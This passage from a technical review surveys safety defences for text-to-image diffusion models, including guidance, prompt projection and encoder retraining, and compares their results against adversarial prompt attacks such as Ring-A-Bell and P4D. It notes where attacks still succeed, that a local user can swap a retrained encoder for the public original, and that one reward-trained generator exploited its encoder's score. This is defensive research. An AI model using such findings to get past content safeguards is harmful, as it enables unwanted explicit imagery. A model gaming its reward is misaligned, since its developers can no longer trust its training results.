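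The test with a growing list of concepts, in which adding Picasso more than doubled FID, points to the same difficulty. The longer list also weakened the protection against nudity. The P4D detection rate was 0.23 for nudity alone, 0.24 with Mickey Mouse and Elsa added, and 0.34 with Picasso added as well. Sakurai and colleagues blame the shrinking safe zone, yet the first two additions did no measurable harm to image quality. At a threshold of 0.19, the cap around Picasso may contain many ordinary pictures. The experiment added the concepts in only one order, so it can't separate the effect of adding a fourth concept from the effect of adding Picasso in particular.

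Sakurai and colleagues also show individual failures in which some indirect or adversarial prompts still produced nudity, occasionally because signs of it appeared too late in denoising. In others, the nudity disappeared along with the subject, leaving an abstract texture or an unrelated object. The loss contains no term for faithfulness to the prompt, so when the banned concept is closely tied to the main subject, removing the subject can be the easiest way to bring the loss to zero.

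Images generated from harmless prompts sometimes lost legitimate textures or objects. Repeated updates could also cause blur, banding or distorted shapes, because each update lowers the loss at one sampling step without accounting for the others. Sakurai and colleagues suggest using stronger encoders, or several at once, and adding an explicit penalty for departing from the prompt. The penalty would directly address the lost subjects, but it might also preserve some of the nudity the prompt asked for.

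### Steering through the text instead of the image

The derivation from Bayes' rule adds the gradient to the noisy image, whereas T2S2 uses it to change the text conditioning. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compare the two directly. Their method, STG, starts with a safety function g, which is higher for safer images. During sampling it applies g to the clean-image estimate and updates the text embedding c:

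c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g(x̂)

Here ρ sets the size of the update. STG then continues sampling from the same noisy image, without a restart.

Changing the text still changes the score of the image. Na and colleagues prove that, for small ρ, the new score equals the old one plus the gradient of

ρ · ∇_c g · ∇_c log p(z | c)

The dot product is large when a change of wording that makes the result safer also makes the current noisy image more probable. STG therefore favours safe images that the generator already associates with some nearby text, which should help keep the results realistic.

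Na and colleagues illustrated the benefit with points on a plane. The unguided points cluster around (1, 0) and the safest location is (1, 2), so with a correctly shaped safety function the guided points should cluster around (1, 1). Guidance applied directly to the points and guidance through c both moved them towards the safe area. Na and colleagues then replaced the function with one that ranked all points in the same order but fell off at a different rate. Direct guidance now gave a distorted cluster, while guidance through c was affected less. This matters for distance rules because the Bayes derivation requires a probability of harm, and a cosine at best ranks images by how harmful they are.

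STG uses an embedding distance for only some of its tasks. For violence, g is the negative CLIP similarity between the image and a text about violence. For an artist's style, g is the similarity to "art" minus the similarity to the artist's name. For nudity, g comes from NudeNet, which Na and colleagues also used to measure success, so their main nudity results are probably somewhat inflated. They also report results from a second classifier as a check.

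The violence test doesn't have this problem, because GPT-4o judged the images. On violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell, at the strictest of three thresholds, the share of acceptable images rose from 4 to 77 per cent for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, and from 11 to 70 per cent for FLUX, a generator from another developer. At the loosest threshold, the share was only 25 per cent for SDXL and 28 per cent for FLUX.

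STG needs a lot of memory because it must store the denoising network's intermediate results to compute gradients through it. Memory use for a batch of four images rose from 8.2 to 45.4 gigabytes, or 22.8 with half precision. At full precision, a batch took between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds depending on the settings, compared with 15.8 without STG.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

SLD avoids this computation because it uses no external encoder and no backpropagation. It builds on classifier-free guidance, the standard way to make an image follow its prompt. The network predicts the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and the sampler amplifies the difference. By Bayes' rule, this difference is proportional to the gradient of log p(prompt | z), which would otherwise have to come from a classifier.

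Schramowski and colleagues add a third prediction, conditioned on a text that lists harms such as violence and nudity. Write ε₀, ε_p and ε_h for the predictions with no text, with the prompt and with the harm text. The sampler then uses

ε₀ + s · [(ε_p − ε₀) − μ · (ε_h − ε₀)]

where s is the usual strength of the prompt. The first bracketed difference pulls the image towards the prompt, and the second pushes it away from the harms.

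SLD controls where the push applies by setting the factor μ separately for each number in the prediction. μ is zero where ε_p − ε_h is at least λ, a cut-off between 0 and 1. Elsewhere it is the absolute difference between ε_p and ε_h times a large constant, capped at 1. (The formula printed in the paper uses a maximum, but the accompanying description of clipping implies a minimum.) SLD can also hold off for some warm-up steps, which preserves the overall composition, and build up momentum where the push keeps going in the same direction.

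The threshold λ applies to differences between noise predictions at one step, so it doesn't define a forbidden region, and SLD has no test for whether a finished image is acceptable. Its settings control how strongly it intervenes. The weak setting has 15 warm-up steps and a threshold of 0, while SLD-Max has no warm-up and a threshold of 1, so it changes nearly every number in the noise prediction from the start. With prompts that led to nudity, the medium setting tended to produce something like a bikini, and stronger settings added progressively more clothing.

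In the original tests, Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. Automatic classifiers flagged 39 per cent of the images without SLD, 29 per cent with the weak setting and 9 per cent with SLD-Max. The last figure is about equal to the classifiers' false-alarm rate, so few harmful images may have remained. However, people had written these prompts for ordinary use, and SLD did much worse on the adversarial prompts in the later comparison with T2S2.

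*Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) offers a reason for such failures. SLD and SAFREE use one description of the harm to decide what to avoid, how much of it is present, which way to push and when to stop. This works when the harm is explicit but is less reliable when an image mixes harmful and harmless content. The paper's add-on estimates at each step how strongly a correction opposes the harm and how much it would disturb the wanted content. It then applies a full correction, a gentler one or none. On Ring-A-Bell, it reduced SLD's attack success rate from 0.481 to 0.089 and SAFREE's from 0.278 to 0.025, and FID improved in both cases. The harm description did not change, so much of the weakness seems to have been in how the two methods used it.

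### Keeping a set distance from particular images

A developer may want to avoid specific pictures, such as copyrighted photographs in the training data. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Shielded Diffusion*, surround each protected image zₖ with a ball of radius r, which they call a shield. Their method, sparse repellency or SPELL, checks at every step whether the clean-image estimate lies inside a shield. If it does, SPELL adds the correction

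(r / ‖x̂ − zₖ‖ − 1) · (x̂ − zₖ)

which moves the estimate straight out to the surface of the ball. With a radius of 60 and an estimate 45 units from a protected image, the factor is 1/3 and the correction is 15 units long. Outside every shield the correction is zero, as with the hinge loss. Kirchhof and colleagues first tried a smoother correction derived from Bayes' rule, but it never vanished completely and they struggled to choose its strength.

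One test of SPELL protected all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Without SPELL, 7.60 per cent of 50,000 generated images fell within 60 units of a training image, and many of the examples shown are near copies. With the most thorough search for nearby protected images, the share fell to 0.16 per cent, but the time per image rose from 2.43 to 13.54 seconds. A quicker search took 4.63 seconds and left 1.08 per cent. Nearly all the added time went into finding the nearest protected images.

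SPELL measures straight-line distance in the compressed space where the diffusion model works. Pictures with similar colours and composition are close together in that space, even if they show different things. SPELL is therefore closer to matching known files than to banning a concept, and a shield around one violent photograph would do little to prevent other violent images. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest measuring distance with a semantic encoder such as DINOv2 but leave this for later work.

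The correction is guaranteed to move an estimate out of all the shields only if the shields don't overlap. Where two shields overlap, their pushes can cancel out. Kirchhof and colleagues didn't see this happen in practice, though the remaining 0.16 per cent shows that the method as they ran it isn't fully reliable.

### What a barrier function guarantees

Control engineers use barrier functions to prove that a system such as a robot stays within safe limits. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) applies them to diffusion models. The developer supplies a function h that is zero or positive for every acceptable output. For a single banned concept, a natural choice would be h(x) = t − cos(f(x), c), which is negative exactly when the image lies inside the cap.

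Pure noise will usually violate the limit, so the method starts with a looser one. It adds an allowance to h that is large enough to make the sum non-negative at the start and that shrinks to zero by the last step. Call this sum H. At every step, the method makes the smallest change to the sample that ensures

H(next) ≥ (1 − αΔ) · H(now)

where Δ is the length of the step and α is a positive constant with αΔ no greater than 1. If H is non-negative now, the right-hand side is non-negative, and so H is non-negative at the next step too. By induction it stays non-negative to the end. The allowance is then zero, which leaves h(x) ≥ 0 for the finished sample. The proof holds for every sequence of random noise and for a safe set of any shape.

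Gadginmath and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the intervention can shift the model's distribution of outputs. A push of a given size adds more to this bound when the noise level is low, which favours acting early, while the noise is still high. Acting early is hard for concept-based steering because the first previews can be vague.

In practice, the program replaces the inequality with a linear approximation, and Gadginmath and colleagues don't prove a limit on the total error this causes. They observed no violations in their main experiments, one of which required a generated bedroom to contain a given picture of a window at a fixed position. The guarantee is also weaker for models such as Stable Diffusion that work in a compressed space. The decoder that turns the result into pixels introduces small errors, and in their tests the method no longer controlled the pixels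 exactly after this step.

Even a perfect implementation would guarantee only that h(x) ≥ 0. Gadginmath and colleagues tried CLIP scores and neural classifiers as barrier functions for the meaning of images, and several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe with high confidence, so the condition already held and the method made no correction. With the cosine barrier above, the theorem would ensure that the final embedding lies outside the cap around "nudity", but a nude picture whose embedding was never in that cap would meet that condition without any steering.

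## Erasing a concept by editing prompts or retraining models

To erase a concept, a developer can edit the prompt's embedding or retrain part of the model before sampling begins. Retraining takes longer to set up but, unlike steering, requires no extra computation for each image.

### Removing a component by projection

Stable Diffusion's denoising network receives a prompt only as vectors from a text encoder. Projection removes the component of such a vector that lies in the subspace spanned by the embeddings of a set of harmful phrases.

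Suppose the developer has K phrases whose embeddings are c₁ to c_K. Placed side by side as columns, they form a matrix C. All the vectors that result from scaling and adding these columns make up a subspace, which is a line for one phrase and a plane for two phrases that point in different directions. The point of the subspace nearest to a prompt vector p is Cz, for some list of weights z. The remainder p − Cz must be at right angles to every column, because otherwise a change in the weights would bring Cz closer to p. This condition determines the weights:

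Cᵀ(p − Cz) = 0, so z = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀp

The part of p inside the subspace is therefore Pp, with P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, and the erased vector is what remains:

p′ = (I − P)p

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. p′ has a cosine of exactly 0 with every phrase on the list, unless p′ is the zero vector.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the list has one phrase c = (4, 3) and the prompt is p = (5, 10). The dot product c · p is 50 and c · c is 25, so z = 2 and the part to remove is 2c = (8, 6). Subtracting it leaves (−3, 4), and the cosine with c falls from 0.89 to 0. If the list had a second phrase not parallel to c, the two would span the whole plane and projection would remove the entire prompt. In 768 dimensions, a handful of phrases leaves most directions intact, although a subspace pooled from varied phrases can include harmless directions.

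Projection has no threshold, so it removes a prompt's component along the "nudity" direction however small that component is. Harmless prompts have this component too, because text embeddings lie in a narrow cone and nearly all of them point slightly towards "nudity". Projecting every word of every prompt would therefore alter harmless requests, such as one for a bowl of fruit.

### SAFREE: projecting only the suspicious words

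Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, limit the projection to the tokens that pull a prompt towards the harmful subspace. For nudity, the columns of C come from phrases such as "sexual acts" and "pornography". The program tests each token by leaving it out. It averages the embeddings of all the other tokens and measures how far this average lies from the subspace:

dᵢ = ‖(I − P) · (average without token i)‖

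If removing a word moves the rest of the prompt away from the subspace, that word was bringing the prompt closer to it. The program selects token i if dᵢ, the prompt's distance from the subspace without that token, is more than 1 per cent above the mean distance for the other tokens. Suppose a five-token prompt has distances of 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.4. The program selects only the last token, whose distance is 4 per cent above the mean of the others (10.0).

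This comparison uses only one prompt, so if every token pulls equally towards the subspace, all the distances are the same and the program selects nothing. A single word also shifts the average less in a long prompt than in a short one. Harmful meaning spread over many words may therefore get through.

SAFREE replaces each selected token's embedding with P_in(I − P)p and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The extra matrix P_in projects the result back onto the space spanned by the prompt's leave-one-out averages. This is meant to keep the edited prompt coherent, since the generator may respond badly to vectors unlike those of real text.

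The second projection can undo part of the first. In the two-dimensional example, erasure left (−3, 4). If the prompt's own space were the line through (5, 10), projecting back onto it would give (1, 2), in the same direction as the original prompt. Real prompts span many more dimensions, so much less of the erasure should be undone. The formula still doesn't guarantee a result at right angles to the harmful phrases, although Yoon and colleagues describe it that way.

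The program then decides for how many denoising steps to use the edited prompt:

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and p_proj is the fully projected prompt. After rounding, this gives 5 steps if projection leaves the prompt's direction unchanged and 7 if it turns the prompt by 90 degrees. A last component works on the generator's internal features. It compares their coarse spatial patterns under the original and edited prompts, and weakens those that the edited prompt has made stronger.

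Most of the protection seems to come from finding the right tokens. On the adversarial prompts of P4D, the attack success rate (the share of prompts that still produce a nude image) was 0.987 without a defence. Token selection with projection reduced it to 0.417, and the complete method to 0.384. Simply replacing the selected tokens with blank ones gave 0.430, and on another set, MMA-Diffusion, blank tokens did better than projection, at 0.512 against 0.597. Projection's advantage was in image quality, and it was small, with an FID of 36.5 against 37.6. (These FID scores compare images with the original model's output rather than with photographs, so they are not comparable with those in earlier sections.)

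SAFREE also works on other concepts and models. When it was used to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised the style in 35 per cent of images generated from prompts for it, down from 95 per cent, while recognition of other artists fell from 95 to 85 per cent. On CogVideoX, a video generator, the share of unsafe videos fell from 76 to 30 per cent for sexual prompts but only from 80 to 59 per cent for violent ones. SAFREE took 9.85 seconds to generate an image, about the same as SLD-Max and roughly 45 per cent longer than models with edited weights.

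Later tests were less favourable. Sakurai and colleagues found almost no effect on the ordinary I2P prompts, where Yoon and colleagues had reported a fall in nudity from 0.178 to 0.034. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025), tested it as a competitor to their own defence and found that most Ring-A-Bell attacks still worked:

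| Who ran the test | Ring-A-Bell, no defence | Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE | P4D, no defence | P4D, SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 0.831 | 0.114 | 0.987 | 0.384 |
| Sakurai and colleagues | 0.620 | 0.253 | 0.728 | 0.544 |
| Ahn and Jung | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.949 | 0.489 |

All three groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or the closely related 1.5. Differences in their prompt selections and detector settings probably account for much of the spread in results, and each group was also promoting its own method. SAFREE clearly blocks some attacks, but a success rate from any one of these tests is weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

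### Training the generator against an encoder's score

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, May 2026) retrains the image generator and leaves the prompt unchanged. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores generated images and adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. The scores come from HPSv2, a frozen encoder made by tuning CLIP to human preferences between images.

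The obvious reward is the cosine between an image and its prompt. For a prompt that asks for nudity, however, this would train the model to produce better nudes. The team therefore changes the text side of the comparison. They embed five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". If s̄ is the mean of the safe embeddings and ū the mean of the unsafe ones, the safety direction is

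v = (s̄ − ū) / ‖s̄ − ū‖

A prompt with embedding z counts as unsafe if z · v is negative. For such a prompt, the program computes a shifted vector

z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖, with α = 0.5

and uses cos(image, z′) as the reward. Safe prompts keep the ordinary reward, cos(image, z). The generator always receives the original prompt, so it learns to answer an unsafe request with an image that fits the shifted description.

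A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the first coordinate measure safety, so that v = (1, 0), and let the second measure how well an image shows the requested person. An unsafe prompt at (−0.28, 0.96) shifts to about (0.22, 0.97). The rewards for three possible images are then:

| Image | Embedding | Reward with the original prompt | Reward with the shifted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.65 |
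| Clothed person | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Wholesome picture of something else | (1, 0) | −0.28 | 0.22 |

With the shift, the clothed person ranks first and the unrelated picture still scores badly. Dropping the subject, as T2S2 sometimes did, therefore does not improve the model's score.

The program generates 16 images for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The generator learns only from differences between images made from the same prompt. This suits a CLIP-family encoder, whose absolute scores mean little. It also keeps one kind of prompt from dominating the training, even though rewards were about 0.25 to 0.30 for ordinary prompts and less than 0.08 for explicit images made from unsafe prompts.

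Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts about nudity and 7,100 harmless ones describing arrangements of objects. They used low-rank updates to adjust only 2.4 million parameters, less than 0.3 per cent of the denoising network's total. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far at each update.

### What SafeDiffusion-R1 achieved, and with which anchors

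According to the paper's summary, the share of inappropriate images on I2P fell from 48.9 to 18.07 per cent, and nudity detections fell from 646 to 15. These two results come from different models. The main model used safe and unsafe anchor phrases, while the other used only unsafe phrases, with an empty prompt in place of the safe ones.

| Model | Nude body parts detected | Inappropriate images | FID (lower is better) |
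|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 48.9% | 37.35 |
| Safe and unsafe anchors | 31 | 18.07% | 52.28 |
| Unsafe anchors only | 15 | 33.43% | 48.50 |

The main model is better than the model without safe anchors, despite its higher nudity count. NudeNet made 31 detections for the main model and 15 for the other, but 27 and 12 of these were feet, bellies and armpits, leaving four and three. The model without safe anchors produced nearly twice as many inappropriate images according to Q16, a classifier that looks for many kinds of disturbing content.

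The main model improved on violence (from 46.3 to 17.33 per cent) and self-harm (from 47.9 to 15.86) even though its unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity. Kumar and colleagues present this as generalisation to unseen harms. The reward may explain part of the improvement, because two of their five safe phrases mention the absence of violence, gore or weapons, so it favoured non-violent images from the start. The model improved less on harassment and illegal activity, which none of the anchors mention, and both remained at about 25 per cent.

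A longer anchor list can make a model much worse at following prompts. On GenEval, which tests whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, the original model scored 42.08 per cent and the main model 47.83. A variant with a larger and more diverse set of anchors scored 10.8. Its longer list of safe phrases includes "a delicious food photograph" and "a cute animal photo", so the average of the list probably represents a pleasant stock photograph more than the absence of harm. Training with about 30,000 varied safety prompts worked much better, with a GenEval score of 48.8 and a nudity rate of 0.5 per cent.

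The team's gain on GenEval comes partly from the training data, since the 7,100 harmless prompts came from a collection modelled on that test. With nudity prompts alone, the score was 44.12, still slightly above the original. With the full data, accuracy on pictures of two objects rose from 39.65 to 61.36 per cent, while counting got slightly worse. FID rose by 15 points, meaning the model's output moved further from real photographs. The team attributes this to training on generated images.

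In another experiment, the team rewarded the model only for low similarity to unsafe prompts. The mean nudity score on their test prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the images lost their structure and matched no prompt. This is an early sign that a generator can exploit a frozen encoder's score. The shifted reward lowered the nudity score to 0.002 without these problems.

### Retraining the text encoder

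A developer can also retrain the text encoder instead of the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text conditioning from CLIP's text encoder, so an encoder that gives "a nude woman" the embedding of a harmless phrase will make the generator draw something harmless. The retrained encoder's embedding geometry is no longer frozen, but these methods keep a frozen copy of the original encoder because its embeddings supply the training targets.

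The central design choice is where to send an unsafe prompt. DES (Distorting Embedding Space), Ahn and Jung's method, sends it far away. Its training data consist of 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. For each unsafe prompt, the program searches all the safe ones for the embedding s* with the lowest cosine to it. Even these distant safe prompts had a positive cosine with "nudity", so the program subtracts a multiple of the nudity vector n:

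target = s* − λ · n / ‖n‖

Training then combines three losses. The first pulls each unsafe prompt's embedding towards its target. The second keeps safe prompts near their original embeddings, with an adjustment meant to hold clearly harmless prompts more firmly than those already close to nudity. The third moves the embedding of the word "nudity" to that of an empty prompt, to defend against attacks such as Ring-A-Bell, which extract a concept's vector from the encoder and search for prompts that match it.

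Training on the CLIP encoder takes about 90 seconds. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average success rate of four sets of adversarial prompts fell from 78.04 to 0.52 per cent. On I2P, NudeNet found 16 body parts instead of 851, and 15 of the 16 were feet, bellies or armpits. For FLUX.1, which has more than one text encoder, the rate fell from 56.38 to 8.86 per cent in the detailed results, though the paper's abstract gives 9.47. With full access to the retrained model, the strongest of four attacks still succeeded 18.31 per cent of the time.

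DES trains only on ordinary readable prompts, yet it also stops adversarial prompts that look like gibberish. Ahn and Jung found that the adversarial prompts had positive cosines with "nudity" before training and negative ones afterwards, so they apparently occupied the same part of the space as the readable unsafe prompts and moved with them. The drawback of a distant target is that the user may get an unrelated image. In one example, an adversarial prompt produced a painting of a fox.

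*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2026) pairs each unsafe caption with the most similar safe caption in the training set, as measured by the frozen text encoder. It was a response to Safe-CLIP, an earlier method that paired each unsafe caption with one fixed safe caption, often a poor match. In the paper's example, Safe-CLIP paired a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with a fruit-and-cake scene. The nearest safe caption describes a child at a table with some food, which keeps most of the original scene.

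SafeR-CLIP retrains CLIP's image encoder as well as its text encoder. For an unsafe image, one of its losses is

log(1 + exp(cos(image, unsafe caption) − cos(image, safe caption)))

This loss falls as the image moves closer to the safe caption than to the unsafe one. Safe-CLIP's version also pushed the image away from every other safe caption in the batch, including reasonable alternatives. Training starts with pairs that are already similar and adds harder ones later.

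SafeR-CLIP was meant to preserve CLIP's general abilities, and it partly succeeds. The original CLIP classified images from typed class names with an average accuracy of 74.3 per cent across 11 datasets. Accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent with Safe-CLIP and 60.2 with SafeR-CLIP. When Yousaf and colleagues trained CLIP on safe data alone, without redirecting unsafe concepts, accuracy fell to 67.3 per cent. About half of SafeR-CLIP's loss may therefore come from retraining rather than from moving unsafe concepts. As the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeR-CLIP cut the average rate of inappropriate images on I2P from 37.1 to 16.0 per cent, nearly the same as Safe-CLIP's 16.1.

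### ShieldCLIP and the problem of mislabelled pairs

In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) argue that the training data cause much of the trouble. Researchers can't collect real unsafe images on a large scale, so they have a language model rewrite a safe caption into an unsafe one and then generate a picture from it. Earlier methods treated both the new caption and the picture as unsafe. But a caption about fraud may produce an ordinary office scene, and a harmless caption about an operating theatre may produce a disturbing picture.

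The team built a dataset of 195,000 examples, each with a real photograph, its caption, a rewritten caption and a generated image. Automatic classifiers labelled the rewritten caption and the generated image separately as safe or unsafe. Both were unsafe in only 52.3 per cent of examples, just the caption in 30.5 per cent, just the image in 8.4 per cent, and neither in 8.8 per cent. People who checked 1,000 pairs agreed with 86 per cent of the caption labels and 81 per cent of the image labels, so some of the labels are wrong.

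ShieldCLIP keeps the embedding of anything labelled safe near its original position. It moves an unsafe caption's embedding to the frozen embedding of the real caption it came from, and an unsafe image's embedding to that of the real photograph. If only one item in an image-caption pair is unsafe, another loss pulls its embedding towards that of the safe one. If both are unsafe, a further loss keeps their embeddings matched as they move.

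Poppi and colleagues compared the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating five images for each I2P prompt. NudeNet and Q16 had also labelled the training images, which could have favoured ShieldCLIP, so the team repeated the evaluation with LlavaGuard, a separate moderation model.

| Text encoder | Target for an unsafe prompt | Harmful images (NudeNet and Q16) | Harmful images (LlavaGuard) |
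|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 38.1% | 24.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | Most similar safe caption | 16.8% | 8.7% |
| DES | Least similar safe prompt, minus nudity | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | The real caption behind it | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The results for ShieldCLIP and DES are close enough that the choice between them would depend on other factors. The comparison on SDXL is unfair to DES, because the only published DES version of SDXL's second text encoder covers only sexual content. The gap there was much larger, with ShieldCLIP at 4.6 per cent and DES at 16.3 per cent.

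The separate labels appear to help. Safe-CLIP with its original data left 21.8 per cent of I2P images harmful. The new data alone reduced this to 8.1 per cent, the new training objective alone to 7.4, and the two together to 3.5. In a blind comparison of 1,200 image pairs, 20 people strongly preferred ShieldCLIP to Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and another method for both safety and faithfulness to the prompt. The comparison did not include DES.

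Stronger redirection still lowers image quality. The team varied the weights of the losses and measured the percentage of harmful images generated from their own unsafe prompts. The mildest setting left 3.3 per cent of images harmful, with an FID (where lower is better) of 15.1, and the strongest left 0.7 per cent, with an FID of 19.6. They chose a setting between these, with 1.0 per cent harmful and an FID of 17.8. When they dropped the contrastive losses and used only those that pull individual embeddings towards targets, FID rose to 80.3.

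A retrained CLIP of this kind is a poor basis for an output filter. SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP are trained to give an explicit photograph an embedding close to that of a harmless one, so a checker that used their embeddings would let the photograph through. A developer who wants both defences should keep the original encoder for the filter. The retrained text encoder also works only while it stays in place, and anyone running the model at home can replace it with the original, which is public.

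### Hidden damage to harmless prompts

DES appeared to do almost no harm to image quality. Its FID was slightly better than the original model's, and its CLIP score was only about one point lower. In July, *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) showed that these measures miss much of the loss in quality. Some of the team also worked on SafeR-CLIP, which does badly in their tests too.

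FID doesn't check images against their prompts, and the CLIP score can stay high when an image shows the right subject with the wrong details. The study instead used TIFA, a benchmark with about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions about what the images should contain. If a prompt asks for a bird with a yellow beak, a vision-language model answers a question about the beak's colour in the generated image. The study also used four parts of GenEval.

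| Model | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | GenEval (four parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 39.5 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| SAGE, the study's own method | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES lost 4.7 points on TIFA, or 6.2 per cent of the original score. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on questions about spatial relations, but by 13.0 points on questions about food, from 84.1 to 71.1, even though the encoder was not trained to suppress food.

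Yousaf and colleagues looked for the cause in the distances between the embeddings of harmless prompts. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and measured the spread, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For vectors of that length, the spread equals 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs (including each vector paired with itself), so a smaller spread means the embeddings have become more alike. DES reduced the spread to 0.80 of its original value. If the average cosine had been 0.5, for example, it would now be 0.6. For food prompts, DES reduced the spread to 0.68 of its original value.

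They also compared each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after training. The overlap score is the number of neighbours common to both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If three of the five stay the same, the score is 3/7, or 0.43. Across the question categories, a smaller spread and a lower overlap both went with a larger loss on TIFA, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.90. These correlations are based on only 11 categories, and they can't show that the distortion caused the errors.

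The distortion is possible because DES and similar methods protect each harmless prompt separately. Suppose the embeddings of two prompts start 40 degrees apart and training keeps each at a cosine of 0.95 with its original, which looks like excellent preservation. Each embedding can still turn by about 18 degrees. If the two turn towards each other, they end up less than 4 degrees apart, and the generator may not reliably distinguish "two dogs" from "three dogs".

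SAGE tests this explanation by adding two losses to DES. One applies whenever the spread falls below that of the original encoder. The other preserves the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. SAGE computes it after adding the nudity direction to the embeddings, to avoid restoring unsafe associations along with the harmless ones.

Preserving the spread alone raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, and preserving the neighbourhoods alone raised it to 76.0, close to the original 76.3. These results suggest more strongly than the correlations do that the distorted distances cause much of the damage. But with the neighbourhood loss alone, the attack success rate rose from 1.0 to 1.7 per cent. With both losses, TIFA was 75.4 and the attack success rate was 1.2 per cent.

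SafeR-CLIP moves unsafe prompts as little as possible and DES moves them as far as it can, yet SafeR-CLIP did more harm to ordinary prompts. This result also complicates the case for nearby targets, although the two methods train differently. SafeR-CLIP makes nine passes through a much larger dataset at ten times DES's learning rate, while DES makes two passes. How well training preserves the relative positions of harmless prompts may well matter more than how far it moves unsafe ones.

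## How thresholds and margins are chosen

A distance rule needs a threshold, but a cosine alone isn't enough to choose one. This is largely because of the modality gap, the separation between image embeddings and text embeddings.

### Why a raw similarity has no fixed meaning

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trace the gap to the training objective. An earlier explanation held that the two encoders start with their embeddings in different narrow cones, and that training never brings the cones together. To test this, they trained two encoders of the same design on pairs of distorted copies of handwritten digits, and gave both the same starting weights. The two sets of embeddings overlapped at first, but at a low temperature they separated almost as soon as training began. (The temperature is 1 divided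 by the scale factor s in CLIP's loss, so the 0.01 in this test matches OpenAI's ceiling of 100.)

Training rewards low similarity scores for mismatched image-text pairs, and two encoders with separate weights can lower those scores by moving all the image embeddings away from all the text embeddings. At a low temperature, the loss is small once the right caption scores slightly higher than the others, so training does little to bring the two groups back together.

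In September 2026, Sharma and Saxena measured the gap between image and text embeddings in CLIP and in SigLIP, a similar family of encoders from Google. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

Let g be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let β be an embedding's coordinate along it. The cosine between an image embedding u and a concept vector c then splits into two parts:

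cos(u, c) = u⊥ · c⊥ + β_u β_c

Here u⊥ and c⊥ are the two vectors with their components along g removed. Images cluster around an average coordinate β̄, so for a typical image the second part is close to β̄β_c. This offset is nearly the same for every image but differs between phrases.

Suppose the average image has a coordinate of 0.4, "nudity" has −0.40 and "Pablo Picasso" has −0.30. Multiplying the image's coordinate by each concept's gives offsets of −0.16 and −0.12. With a shared threshold of 0.19, the rest of the similarity must exceed 0.35 for nudity but only 0.31 for Picasso, so the rule fires on weaker resemblances to Picasso.

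These numbers are invented, but real offsets differ enough to affect results. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average offset from images before classifying them, 27 per cent of the predictions changed. Accuracy fell from 60.7 to 58.7 per cent, because the change introduced errors in 7.8 per cent of the classifications and corrected 5.8 per cent. Subtracting each modality's full average, which also changes other directions, raised accuracy by 2.5 points. A developer can therefore alter the gap in a frozen encoder, but the result depends on the exact operation, and every threshold needs retesting afterwards.

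Each encoder has its own gap and spread of scores, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't carry over to another. Even within one encoder, the right threshold depends on what is being compared. In *TIDIER*, Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) tried to link new slurs and coded terms to known hateful concepts by comparing short text queries with averages of image embeddings from a small version of CLIP. They observed cosines between 0.087 and 0.149, so a threshold of 0.19 would have matched nothing. They found no useful fixed threshold for this task and used a language model instead.

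### T2S2's threshold of 0.19

A cosine of 0.19, or an angle of about 79 degrees, is high for two random directions in 768 dimensions. Their cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so 0.19 is more than five standard deviations above the average. But real embeddings cluster in cones and share an offset, so the threshold should be judged by how actual nude and harmless images score, not by comparison with random directions.

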